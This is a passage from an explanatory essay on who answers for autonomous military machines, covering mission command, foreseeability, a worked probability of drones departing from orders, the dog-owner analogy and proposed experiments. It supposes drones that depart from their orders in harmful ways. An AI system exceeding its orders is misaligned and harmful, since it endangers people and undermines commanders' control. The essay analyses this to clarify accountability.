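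Delegation does not excuse a commander in human units either. Justice Paul Brereton's inquiry into alleged Australian war crimes in Afghanistan found no evidence that officers at platoon level or above knew of the crimes, and added that close supervision would have been inconsistent with mission command. In the Lieber Institute's *Mission Command Responsibility* (2025), legal scholar Samuel White objects that commanders can delegate decisions but not accountability, and that the law requires them to have systems for preventing and detecting crimes.

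However, the reply combines two kinds of responsibility. Commanders answer for subordinates' crimes that they fail to prevent or punish. A machine cannot commit a crime, so this doctrine does not apply neatly to it. Commanders answer for weapons because they chose to use them and could foresee the effects. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) therefore treats predictability as the central problem, since the law "does not require weapons to possess intent". But initiative is useful because it lets a machine do things its commander did not specifically foresee.

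A commander can answer for a drone's harmful action without having foreseen that particular action. Suppose tests show that a drone has a 1 percent chance per mission of departing from its orders in a harmful way. A commander who launches 100 drones cannot know which, if any, will do so, but if failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). By launching them, the commander accepts that risk and can answer for it. Launching the drones without such tests is itself a fault.

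Responsibility is hard to assign when a well-tested machine does something nobody could reasonably have expected. Devitt explains that people are not normally morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen. The Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice* uses Deane Baker's comparison with a dog owner, who is accountable for an unexpected attack even after training the dog properly. An armed force could similarly make an officer explain what the machine did, and the state could compensate the victims. This would provide accountability without finding anyone guilty, which may not satisfy people who want someone to deserve punishment.

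How armed forces assign blame will also affect how much initiative machines get. If all the blame falls on the officers who launch the machines, those officers have a reason to set narrow limits. McCallum suspects that people who are personally liable for an outcome may prefer to rely on other people rather than machines.

### What evidence could settle

Experiments can measure how often a machine stays within the commander's intent when it departs from an order. They can also test how well commanders predict a machine's behaviour after training with it, and whether officers understand each other better after working together for a year. If machines matched experienced officers across a wide range of situations in which the plan had failed, Bunker's argument about ability would fail. If they did well only in situations like those in training, Hepworth and colleagues would be wrong to answer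 "yes" for disciplined initiative.

No experiment can show whether a subordinate must be capable of loyalty, or of deserving blame, to be under command. Someone who believes it must could accept every test result and still call the machine a very capable weapon under control, while Hepworth and colleagues could say the same machine was under command.

The choice of words can still have practical effects. Hepworth and colleagues suggest giving robots the equivalent of a rank, to show which missions they suit and where they fit in the command structure. They say the aim is not to make robots seem human, but soldiers who can mistake a reward quirk for affection may attach a lot of meaning to a rank. Calling a machine a subordinate rather than a weapon encourages people to ask whether anyone supervised it properly, rather than whether its effects were foreseeable. An inquiry would need to ask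 both questions, and armed forces could make that easier by recording, before launch, which officer is responsible for each permission the machine receives.
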